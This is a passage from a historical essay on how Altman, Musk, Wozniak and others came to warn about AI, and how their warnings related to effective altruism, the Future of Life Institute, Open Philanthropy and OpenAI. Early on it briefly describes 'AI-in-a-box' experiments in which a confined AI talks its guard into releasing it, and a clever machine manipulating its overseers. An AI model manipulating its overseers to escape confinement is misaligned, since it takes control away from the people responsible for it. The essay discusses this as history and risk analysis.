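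Altman's case for regulation was partly practical. Most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws, so even a modest rule would influence what they funded. Altman thought American companies were so far ahead that light regulation would not let another country overtake them. He wanted a new agency to do the regulating because he believed the technology industry no longer trusted the government. He expected the first serious dangers to come from people and machines working together, for instance to wreck financial markets or air traffic control.

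Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the third proposal. He expected the second to prevent only accidents, since a clever machine could manipulate the people guarding it. He referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box" experiments. In the best known of these, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person to let him out.

Altman's programme went well beyond Musk's brief remark about oversight, and there is no sign that he took it from Bostrom's book or from effective altruists.

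### Who read the drafts

Karnofsky was one of seven people Altman thanked for commenting on drafts of both essays. The others included Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher and friend of Karnofsky's, whom Altman thanked "especially". Most of the rest came from the start-up world.

Altman had planned to write only about regulation, but he explained that once a few people had read drafts, "it became clear" that he also needed an essay on why anyone should be afraid. He added that essay after hearing from a group that included a leading effective altruist and the head of MIRI, and it contains the sentence about the greatest threat to humanity that people still quote. He did not say which readers had asked for it. An investor with no interest in the subject is the most likely to have needed persuading, and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser are the least likely.

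Altman left clearer evidence of contact with the movement before his first warning than any of the other public figures did. But it is only evidence of consultation, and people usually show a draft to those they already know are interested. Altman's interest in AI went back to Stanford, he named Bostrom as his best source, and Karnofsky had only just come to take the risk seriously himself. People in the movement probably helped Altman sharpen and publish a worry he already had.

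Years later, according to Alton in *The end is nigh*, Altman described Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He reportedly also said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, though Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that nobody knew how to build it safely. Alton also calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind effective altruism, which is truer of the movement's work on AI than of its work on poverty. If both accounts are right, Altman and the effective altruists who worried about AI had learned from the same person, whose writing on the subject was older than the movement.

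Altman doesn't seem to have been copying Musk. Neither of the 2015 essays mentions Musk or Hawking, though in Fortune (2023) Altman credited Musk with teaching him the importance of investing in difficult technology.

### From fighting it to building it

Altman approached Musk soon after publishing the essays. According to Musk, Altman asked him in March 2015 to help draft an open letter to the American government about AI, and by April Hassabis had heard about the letter from several people. Musk alleges that this letter came out that October with more than eleven thousand signatures, but he has probably confused it with the Future of Life Institute's letter on AI research.

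On the evening of 25 May, Altman emailed Musk a different plan, in a message that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". In June Altman proposed holding back the letter to the government until the laboratory was under way.

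Within three months, Altman had gone from "we should fight it" to proposing to build the technology. In his lawsuit, Musk claims that Altman only "purported" to share his concerns. The proposal's emphasis on Google would certainly have appealed to Musk, who had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and Altman may have known that. But the idea behind the plan already appears in Altman's second essay, where he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" because so much depended on who built the first machine. Someone who believes that, and also believes that nobody can stop the technology, has a reason to join the race, though these beliefs are also convenient for someone who wants to join anyway.

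Altman may already have wanted to build AGI when he publicly warned about it. Fortune (2025) quotes him recalling that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort". If he has the year right, the warning cannot be what led him to the project. He may be off by a year, however. Fortune also reports that he was pursuing the researcher Ilya Sutskever in 2014, whereas Musk's complaint dates the recruiting of Sutskever to 2015.

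In May 2023 Altman said he used to imagine "one, extremely capable system", which would have been inherently very dangerous, but now expected billions of copies of less alarming tools. His earlier picture is close to the one in Bostrom's book, where a single project pulls ahead of everybody else. Altman was still somewhat worried, and within a week he signed a one-sentence statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

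### Wozniak follows Hawking and Musk

Wozniak told the *Australian Financial Review* in March 2015 that, "like people including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk have predicted," the future was "scary and very bad for people". According to ITPro's *Wozniak*, he reasoned that if people built devices to take care of everything for them, the devices would eventually think faster than their owners and "get rid of the slow humans" who were running companies.

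Wozniak pictured the machine as an impatient manager. He did not consider what it would be trying to achieve, which was the central problem for Bostrom, Russell and Altman, and he was thinking at least partly about who would have a job. His warning is closer to the passage that alarmed Bill Joy in 1998, about people gradually becoming dependent on machines.

Wozniak also had his own reason for speaking up. Tegmark (2015), in *Wozniak concerned about AI*, noted that Wozniak had long dismissed the idea that machines might overtake people within decades, but that recent progress had made him reconsider. Entis (2015), in *The Future of AI Is ‘Scary and Very Bad for People’*, adds that this progress had persuaded him that Kurzweil was right. Wozniak therefore gave two explanations, the technology and the famous men who had spoken before him, which are hard to separate because the progress and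 the warnings had been in the news together. But Kurzweil expected the future to be good, so Wozniak's conclusion that it would be bad came from Hawking and Musk, at least by his own account.

Wozniak did not know what would happen next. In the same interview, he asked, "Will we be the gods? Will we be the family pets?" and wondered whether people would be ants that get stepped on. Quartz reported that he thought physical limits on computing might prevent any of this.

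Within months, Wozniak had decided that machines would treat people as pets. International Business Times' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* describes his talk at a forum held by the chip maker Freescale, where he said that machines smarter than people would "realise they need us" and look after people. He had begun feeding his dog the same meals he made for himself, to treat it as he hoped machines would treat him. He still expected machines to become more intelligent than people, and had changed only his guess about how they would behave. He gave no good reason for either guess, and a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would not need people.

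Wozniak had no known connection to effective altruism. Any of its ideas that reached him came second-hand through Hawking and Musk, who had both been worried about AI before they had much to do with the movement. His warning is therefore weak evidence for any account of where the fear began. Newspapers and campaigners still counted him among those warning about AI. Tegmark welcomed him to a "growing group of tech pioneers" that had most recently gained Gates, and Entis listed him after Musk, Gates and Hawking. Gates had cited Musk, and Wozniak had cited Musk and Hawking, so the four apparently separate judgements were partly one judgement repeated, much as Galanos described.

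In 2023 Wozniak joined Musk again, signing a letter that asked for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that three years later he hardly used the technology and found its writing "too dry and too perfect".

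## Money and meetings that linked the public figures to the movement

Most of the documented links between the public figures and effective altruism involve the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and four others founded near Boston in the spring of 2014. Hawking and Musk joined its advisory board, Musk gave it $10 million, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation closest to the movement, also funded it. Most of the meetings between the public figures and people in the movement took place after the figures had given their warnings, so those meetings cannot help to explain the warnings.

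### The founders of the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, who did research at an autism centre at Boston University. The institute's *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, two months after the first meeting at Tegmark's house.

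Tegmark had approached the older groups himself. While promoting his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and Chita-Tegmark visited MIRI. He said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. Someone there later recalled asking for something much more modest than a new organisation with a famous advisory board. MIRI was glad to have the new organisation because MIRI decided in 2014 to concentrate on technical research and leave public outreach to others.

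Krakovna announced the institute on LessWrong and asked the forum's readers to help. She described it as a sister organisation of MIRI, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Volunteers ran the institute, and local scientists met members of the rationalist community at its meetings. One early organiser, János Kramár, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

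Tallinn was the founder with the clearest ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy lists GiveWell's 2011 conversations with him among its sources on AI risk. In 2013 he gave a keynote at the first Effective Altruism Summit, as did Singer, Karnofsky and Peter Thiel. He was also a founder of CSER, and he brought the two institutes together. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reports that he spoke at the new institute's launch and gives its mission as supporting work for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". Effective altruists would have recognised this aim, but the mission doesn't mention comparing causes or finding where a dollar does the most good.

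Tegmark recruited the advisory board, which by the end of May included Russell, the geneticist George Church and Hawking. Hawking had given his first warning 13 years earlier, had been on CSER's board for more than a year, and had just put his name to Tegmark's article.

Krakovna did not mention Musk in her announcement. She was proud of the board and would likely have named him if he had been on it, so he probably joined later, though he was a member by January 2015. He first warned about AI in public in June 2014, so the new institute is unlikely to have prompted that warning. CSER might have, because he joined its board at about the same time.

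### The Puerto Rico conference

Tallinn paid for the institute's first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists and banned quoting speakers without permission, so that researchers could discuss the subject without worrying about how the press would portray them.

The organisers had good reason to expect AI researchers to come, because AI researchers helped to plan the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee had eleven members, including Russell, Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. The programme began with the law, the economy and the prospects for human-level AI. The session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came only on the last evening.

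Musk spoke in that session with Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Legg were on the panel that followed. Anything new Musk learned that evening would have come mostly from people whose interest in the subject predated effective altruism.

Effective altruists also attended the conference. Toby Ord came from Oxford, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reported that much of its associated research staff attended. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt represented Open Philanthropy. Geoff Anders, whose organisation had run the 2013 summit, described himself in his conference biography as a member of the movement and wrote that many of its members were deeply interested in AI. But effective altruists were a minority of the roughly 80 people in the group photograph, at least eight of whom came from Google and DeepMind. Hawking, Gates, Altman and Wozniak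 do not appear in the photograph.

### What the signatories asked for

The institute circulated an open letter to the participants and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, including Musk, Hawking, the founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had done much to develop deep learning. Oren Etzioni, who soon became the best-known critic of Bostrom's book, also signed.

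The text was mild enough for people who disagreed strongly to sign it. In four paragraphs, the signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and might help eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they would do what people wanted, and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or future generations, and they did not ask for regulation or slower development. Tegmark was looking for common ground between people who feared a catastrophe and people who thought the press was giving their field a bad name.

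A longer document on research priorities came with the letter. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote it. They divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from tampering with the system.
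- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

A bank or a carmaker has reason to care about all four. Validity is the closest to Bostrom's worry, because a machine could meet its specification perfectly and still turn people into paperclips.

The three men discussed superintelligence cautiously, near the end of their paper. They quoted a panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research on how complex systems behave. They also quoted a Stanford project whose organisers asked whether people "could one day lose control of AI systems", and cited MIRI's work as something researchers could extend or criticise.

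Signing the letter is therefore poor evidence that someone feared extinction. A specialist in self-driving cars could have signed it while thinking only of road accidents. The letter adds little to the evidence about Musk and Hawking, because both had already said far more alarming things in public.

### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. He explained the gift by pointing to the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, and he said he agreed with them, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He had already been warning about AI for seven months, so the letter may explain the timing of his gift but not his worry. His explanation appealed to expert opinion, whereas an effective altruist would have been more likely to talk about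 how much good the money could do.

CSER (2015) welcomed the gift from "CSER advisor Elon Musk" and noted that most of it would go to technical research. Galef (2015) recorded in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* that outlets including *Wired*, TechCrunch and Mashable had covered it within a week.

The institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants and asked for short proposals by 1 March. A notice also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of almost $100 million. In July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes some of them.

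| Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn what people value |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Systems that explain their decisions to people |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when something is unfamiliar |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Keeping the economic effects of AI beneficial |
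| Heather Roff, Denver | Keeping weapons under "meaningful human control" |
| Oxford and Cambridge | A new centre for research on AI policy |

Of these subjects, only Fallenstein's is explicitly about superintelligence. Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon, but most of his donation paid for ordinary academic research, some of which would be useful even if machines never became more intelligent than people.

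Open Philanthropy supplied the rest of the $7 million. Its staff had worked with the institute since the call for proposals went out, and around May, after reading the first applications, they said they expected to give at least $1 million. They settled on $1,186,000 in late June, when they attended the panel's final meeting and saw which good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. About eight of the 37 funded proposals had been below the cutoff before the extra money arrived.

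The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. All the projects began together, so if the panel had promised $200,000 of the first year's money to a one-year project, there would have been no project to fund with the matching $200,000 in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money did not have this condition, so it could pay for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

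Some of Musk's money went to effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts eight grants to people or organisations in the movement, and two more to the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the rationalist community, and to a summer programme it ran. The eight grants were only about a fifth of the projects funded, and Open Philanthropy thought their recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. The movement benefited from Musk's gift, but the gift was not a disguised donation to it.

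The people who chose and received the grants often knew each other. Dewey helped run the competition and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who had written the thesis on the far future and now worked at GiveWell. Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to GiveWell. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, probably because of him, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties itself and thought the panel had not unduly favoured either established academics or the existing circle of AI safety researchers.

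Open Philanthropy was less happy with how the competition was organised. The competition drew fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led it to expect. Finalists learned that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading universities withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that deep learning was under-represented among the winners as a result.

### The panel at Google

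Musk's most visible appearance among effective altruists was at EA Global in August 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism organised the conference and advertised him as a speaker. He sat on a panel about AI with Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI. Musk argued that AI was coming and that people should prepare for it. Russell said the field should be about building intelligent systems that benefit the human race.

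Musk was about to fund work by the other three panellists. The first payments from his programme were due in September and would go to Russell's project, Fallenstein's work at MIRI and the new policy centre, which Bostrom was to lead. An audience member who did not know this might have thought the panellists were four independent experts who happened to agree.

Musk had first warned about AI more than a year before the event, although photographs and reports of it make it easy to think of him as a member of the movement. He and the movement already believed that AI was dangerous when he spoke there. His appearance gave the movement a famous speaker and gave him a sympathetic audience.

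### OpenAI and the grant of 2017

OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its backers, including Altman, Musk, Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, pledged $1 billion. Open Philanthropy was not among them. Altman had proposed the plan to Musk that May, mainly as a counter to Google.

The conference in Puerto Rico may have contributed a little to OpenAI's founding. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to lead OpenAI's research, appears in the group photograph with Musk. Altman does not appear in it, and he already had his own reasons for wanting such a laboratory.

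Open Philanthropy's disagreement with OpenAI's founding strategy suggests that effective altruists were not behind OpenAI. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation recalls disagreeing with OpenAI's original account of the risks and how to reduce them. OpenAI had wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Open Philanthropy thought this might turn out to be wise, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secret, so that nobody could misuse them or cause an accident.

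OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a grant for OpenAI's work in general instead. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee work on safety and governance. The grant was about 25 times what Open Philanthropy had added to Musk's research programme, and not far below the roughly $38 million Musk gave OpenAI.

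Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence over it. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

When Open Philanthropy published the grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and that both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Anyone who looked at OpenAI in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that effective altruists helped run it, but these ties don't explain why Altman and Musk were afraid of AI two or three years earlier.

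### Who had met whom before the first warning

| Speaker | First public warning | Known contact beforehand | Known contact afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | 2001 | None, since the movement did not exist | Boards of CSER and the Future of Life Institute; the 2015 letter |
| Musk | June 2014 | Possibly CSER's board | Puerto Rico, the $10 million gift, EA Global |
| Gates | January 2015 | Praise from Singer for his giving, but nothing about AI | Praise for the research that Musk's gift paid for |
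| Altman | February 2015 | Karnofsky and Muehlhauser commented on his drafts | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI |
| Wozniak | March 2015 | None | The 2023 letter, which the Future of Life Institute organised |

Only Altman is known to have discussed AI with a leading effective altruist before his first warning, and he had written the drafts before they spoke. Musk may have joined CSER's board before June 2014, but the centre was less closely connected to the movement than Bostrom's institute was, and he had already invested in DeepMind to keep watch on AI.

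There may have been earlier contacts that nobody has described, since private conversations often leave no record. Musk knew Thiel well, for instance, and Thiel had spoken at the movement's 2013 summit. But the institutes and the movement had good reason to advertise their famous friends, and did so eagerly from 2014 onwards. If Musk or Gates had been attending their meetings before that, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

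### How the warnings changed the movement's spending

Influence in the opposite direction is easier to document, because Open Philanthropy published its reasoning as it went along. The celebrities did not start the foundation's interest in AI risk, since it had begun a short investigation of the subject in January 2014, before Tegmark's article and Musk's CNBC interview. According to Open Philanthropy's later account, Karnofsky wrote that June that researchers were probably neglecting the problem without good reason, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority.

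Open Philanthropy suspended the investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, because it wanted to see what the experts said there first. Two months after the conference, it called the event "a major update". It said the letter had made it "fairly clear" that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought that useful research could begin. Open Philanthropy published this before it had a grant to justify, so the statement is better evidence than a later recollection would be.

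By August, Open Philanthropy was less sure what the letter meant. Its staff wrote that they did not know how far the signatories had intended to support research on losing control of advanced AI. They saw reason for concern either way. If the signatories had intended to support it, the danger deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they had signed without engaging with the question, that suggested the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so.

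On this reasoning, almost any explanation of the signatures would have strengthened the case for funding. It leaves out the possibility that some signatories had considered the danger, thought it remote, and signed because they liked the rest of the agenda. Etzioni was probably one of them. The letter did show that leading researchers were willing to be associated with the subject, which was much of what Karnofsky had found missing in 2012.

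Musk's gift made Open Philanthropy wonder whether AI was still neglected. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had convinced everyone else too, and that the cause might stop being promising just as he came to see the case for it. But the gift also gave Open Philanthropy something to fund: the first formal competition for academic research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy thought it important that the competition go well, so that good researchers would not be discouraged.

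The opportunity changed how Open Philanthropy's staff spent their time. In March 2015, their highest priority among global risks was hiring a biosecurity specialist. In September, Open Philanthropy reported that investigating the grant had taken a lot of time, and said it should have spent less on this and more on finding the specialist. It had also raised the priority of AI. In March it had thought the field too small to need a full-time specialist, but by September interest was growing so fast that it had hired a contractor to survey the field.

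The contractor was Dewey, who had just helped run the competition Musk paid for. He later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Dewey would work on AI full-time in 2016, and Beckstead and Karnofsky would spend significant time on it.

The conference, the letter and the gift therefore made Open Philanthropy, the movement's most important funder, readier to support work on AI. It would probably have supported this work without Musk, since it was already investigating the area, and Karnofsky gave more weight to how AI researchers had received Bostrom's book. He was also coming to expect transformative AI sooner, for reasons unrelated to any celebrity. Without the gift, though, Open Philanthropy would have had much less to fund in 2015.

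The influence was also partly circular. Tallinn, who had spoken at the movement's 2013 summit, paid for the conference, and a researcher from Bostrom's institute helped write the document that accompanied the letter. Open Philanthropy took the result as a sign of what mainstream experts thought. To a large extent it was, but people the foundation already knew had brought those experts together. In March 2016 the foundation gave the Future of Life Institute another $100,000 for running costs, partly because the institute's efforts "may generate more opportunities for good work in this area", according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*.

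## Whether the warnings rested on the movement's premises

The public figures and the effective altruists who worked on AI agreed that it was dangerous, but they could have reached that conclusion by different arguments. If the public figures had taken their worry from the movement, they would probably have picked up some of its reasoning too. The table compares what they said about AI up to 2015 with five claims that the movement's case depends on.

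| Claim | Hawking | Musk | Gates | Altman | Wozniak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may surpass us | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| They may escape our control | Stated | Stated | Implied | Stated | Stated |
| Extinction would be terrible | Implied | Stated | Left out | Stated | Implied |
| Future people outweigh everyone now alive | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
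| AI is the best use of the next dollar | In part | In part | Left out | In part | Left out |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, because Gates wrote only a few sentences and Wozniak may have been thinking mainly about jobs. But none of the five argued that the number of people who could live in the future outweighs everything else, which is the core of the astronomical-stakes argument.

The warnings did not need to rest on the movement's premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out, step by step, the usual case that AI may escape control, and no step mentions future generations. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so supporters of the argument would recognise this version.

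Hawking, Musk and Altman each made part of the case for funding work on AI risk before other causes. Musk and Altman addressed its scale, calling it the greatest, or probably the greatest, threat to humanity's existence. Hawking and his co-authors addressed its neglectedness when they complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on it. An effective altruist would also have asked how much a given sum could reduce the danger, and what the same sum could do about malaria. None of the three compared AI with other causes in this way.

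Altman came closest to the movement's thinking about extinction. He ranked superintelligence as a greater threat than an engineered virus partly because a virus would probably leave survivors, which recalls Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. But Parfit cared about the long history that survivors could still have. Altman was ranking threats to humanity's continued existence, so a disaster with survivors would rank lower whatever one thinks about the distant future.

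### Counting only people alive today

Suppose that in 2015 somebody gave $10 million to AI safety, as Musk did, and that the money lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. About 7.3 billion people were alive, so:

7.3 billion people ÷ 1 million = 7,300 expected lives saved

$10 million ÷ 7,300 lives = about $1,370 per life

In GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2015), a review from that November, the estimate for saving a child's life with bed nets was about $2,838. The figure in circulation earlier in the year was $3,340, according to *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, a forum post from July. On these numbers the gift to AI safety would save about twice as many lives per dollar as the nets, without counting anybody who had yet to be born. (The comparison slightly flatters AI, because a small child has more years ahead than the average person.)

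To save as many lives per dollar as bed nets, the $10 million would have to save about 3,500 lives, which means cutting the risk by one in 2.1 million. Nobody knew whether it would cut the risk by that much, or at all. GiveWell could draw on trials of bed nets and follow-up surveys of homes that had received them, and it still warned readers not to take its estimate literally. No such evidence supports the one-in-a-million figure for AI, and the result depends almost entirely on that figure.

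| Assumed cut in risk from $10 million | Expected present lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in a million (implied by Wiblin's estimates) | 2.2 million | About $5 |
| 1 in a million | 7,300 | $1,370 |
| 1 in 2.1 million | 3,500 | About $2,840, the same as bed nets |
| 1 in 100 million | 73 | $137,000 |

A donor in 2015 had no good way to tell which of these rows was closest to the truth. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now can therefore be alarmed about AI and still reasonably donate to malaria nets.

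Governments apply a much looser test. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, over 2,000 times what GiveWell thought a donor had to pay. By that standard, even the bottom row of the table is well worth the cost. If the government counted only its own 330 million citizens, it would pay about $3 million a life.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, use a cost-benefit calculation to argue that the case for preventing catastrophes "does not depend on longtermism". They propose a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.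 At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7 per cent a year because the benefit comes later than the cost. About four-fifths of the discounted benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

Here too the assumed effect is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley admit that they lack the space to defend the 0.1-point figure fully. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, and think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would be worth the money only if it cut the risk by at least about 0.06 points, though they think 0.5 points is a better guess. Little of the spending also concerns AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise. Most of the rest would go on pandemics.

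The economist Charles Jones looked at AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025). Somebody who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person in the United States, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. Jones found that in most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on the risk was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. He too notes that the answer depends on how well the spending works.

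Both papers came years after the warnings, so they cannot show what Musk or Hawking was thinking. But their approach was not new. Shulman and Thornley name Richard Posner, a judge who wrote about catastrophes in 2004, as a forerunner, and in 2003 Bostrom had considered the interests of people already alive.

They also give a reason to be cautious about the table of premises. They advise longtermists to make the cost-benefit case to governments, because voters would never accept the sacrifices that the astronomical-stakes argument could require. Somebody who believed that argument might therefore keep quiet about it in public. A short answer on Reddit or television can't rule this out, but Altman's essays are better evidence. He had plenty of room to make the argument, and two of his readers, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, knew it well. His speculation about the Fermi paradox shows that he wasn't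 afraid of sounding strange. If his alarm had come from the number of future lives, he would probably have mentioned it.

### Musk's reasons for settling Mars

Musk came much closer to the movement's reasoning when he talked about Mars. He told the magazine *Aeon* in 2014 that there was a "strong humanitarian argument" for living on more than one planet, because poverty and disease would be "irrelevant" if humanity were extinct. Gizmodo's *We Have a "Duty" to Explore Space, Says Elon Musk* quotes him imagining an announcement that both problems had been solved, "but the bad news is there aren't any humans left". He thought people had "a duty to maintain the light of consciousness". In a passage reproduced on the blog The Frailest Thing (2014), his interviewer took him to mean that going to Mars was as urgent as lifting billions out of poverty.

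Wait But Why's *How (and Why) SpaceX Will Colonize Mars* (2015), which draws on conversations with Musk, traces his plan to colonize Mars to 2001, when a friend asked what he would do after PayPal and he found that NASA had no date for sending people there. Musk worried that the absence of any sign of alien life meant there were "lots of one-planet dead civilizations" in the universe. In 2012 he told the journal *Nature* that humanity needed "planetary redundancy", and Next Nature (2012) noted that Hawking had already made much the same case. Arthur C. Clarke had warned in the 1950s that humanity had "too many eggs in one rather fragile basket".

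Settling Mars makes little sense as a way of saving people who are alive now. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, a paper based on his 2016 talk, Musk put the smallest self-sustaining city at a million people and hoped to bring the price of a ticket down to about $200,000, which comes to $200 billion in tickets alone. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a disaster killing everyone on Earth within a century, the city would save 100,000 people in expectation, at $2 million each, or about 700 times the cost of saving a child with bed nets. Shulman and Thornley say that refuges to help civilisation recover would do little for the present generation. Musk wanted one so badly that he must have thought, as Bostrom and Beckstead did, that the survival of humanity matters in itself, beyond the lives of the people a disaster would kill.

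In the astronomical-stakes argument, twice as many good lives are worth twice as much, so a galaxy full of people is vastly better than one small colony. Musk did not reason this way. A single city that can survive without Earth would fulfil a duty to ensure humanity's survival. His view is closer to that of Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project. When Musk explained why anyone should go to Mars, he described two paths, one ending in "some eventual extinction event" and the other leading into space, and gave no estimate of how many people might live on either.

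Journalists have sometimes supplied the missing premise. Deccan Herald explains that there may be "many, many, many more future people than there are current ones", and then presents Musk's plans as an application of the idea, but in the words it quotes, Musk himself compares a colony to life insurance. He later moved closer to this premise, speaking in January 2024 of the need to "increase the number of conscious beings" (Fortune, 2024). By then, however, he had recommended MacAskill's book on longtermism, so the remark is poor evidence of what he believed ten years earlier.

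His argument about poverty is also weaker than the movement's. Extinction would make poverty irrelevant only once it happened, and a child who survives malaria in 2014 may live for another sixty years, which are worth having even if humanity dies out in 2200. To show that Mars deserves the money more, Musk would have had to say how likely a disaster was and how much a colony would help. He called Armageddon an "unlikely possibility" in 2012, and in 2016 he said he had no "immediate doomsday prophecy". With a danger that remote, the case for Mars over malaria depends on multiplying the probability of disaster by the benefit of a colony, as effective altruists would have done.

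*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, shows how such an assessment might go. It defends Musk against *The Economist*, which had dismissed his fears as "claptrap". The post puts the natural risk of extinction at no more than about one in a million a year, equivalent to 7,200 deaths annually, and the risk from human activity far higher. But its main reason for concern is the loss of all future generations. It applies the test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. It argues that refuges on Earth would be far cheaper than a Martian city, and that a base on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages. The post admires Musk for trying to make an intractable problem tractable, but finds it "somewhat unclear" that space offers the most for the money.

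The same post concedes that a hostile AI would be unlikely to spare the second planet. Hassabis reportedly told Musk the same thing in 2012. According to Arena Magazine, Musk had believed until then that SpaceX and Tesla had secured the survival of consciousness. If that is right, he first took AI seriously because it exposed a flaw in his own plan, and LessWrong readers who were unsure in 2014 whether he reasoned as they did had good reason to be.

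### What the public heard of Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* could have carried the movement's premises to the people who recommended it, who according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) included Altman, Gates, Musk and Thiel. Very little of the book reached the newspapers. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, complained in his review for the journal *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media". Opinion writers kept trying to debunk Musk and Gates by listing things that AI could not yet do. For example, two days after Gates answered the question on Reddit, *Popular Science* ran an article headed "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better".

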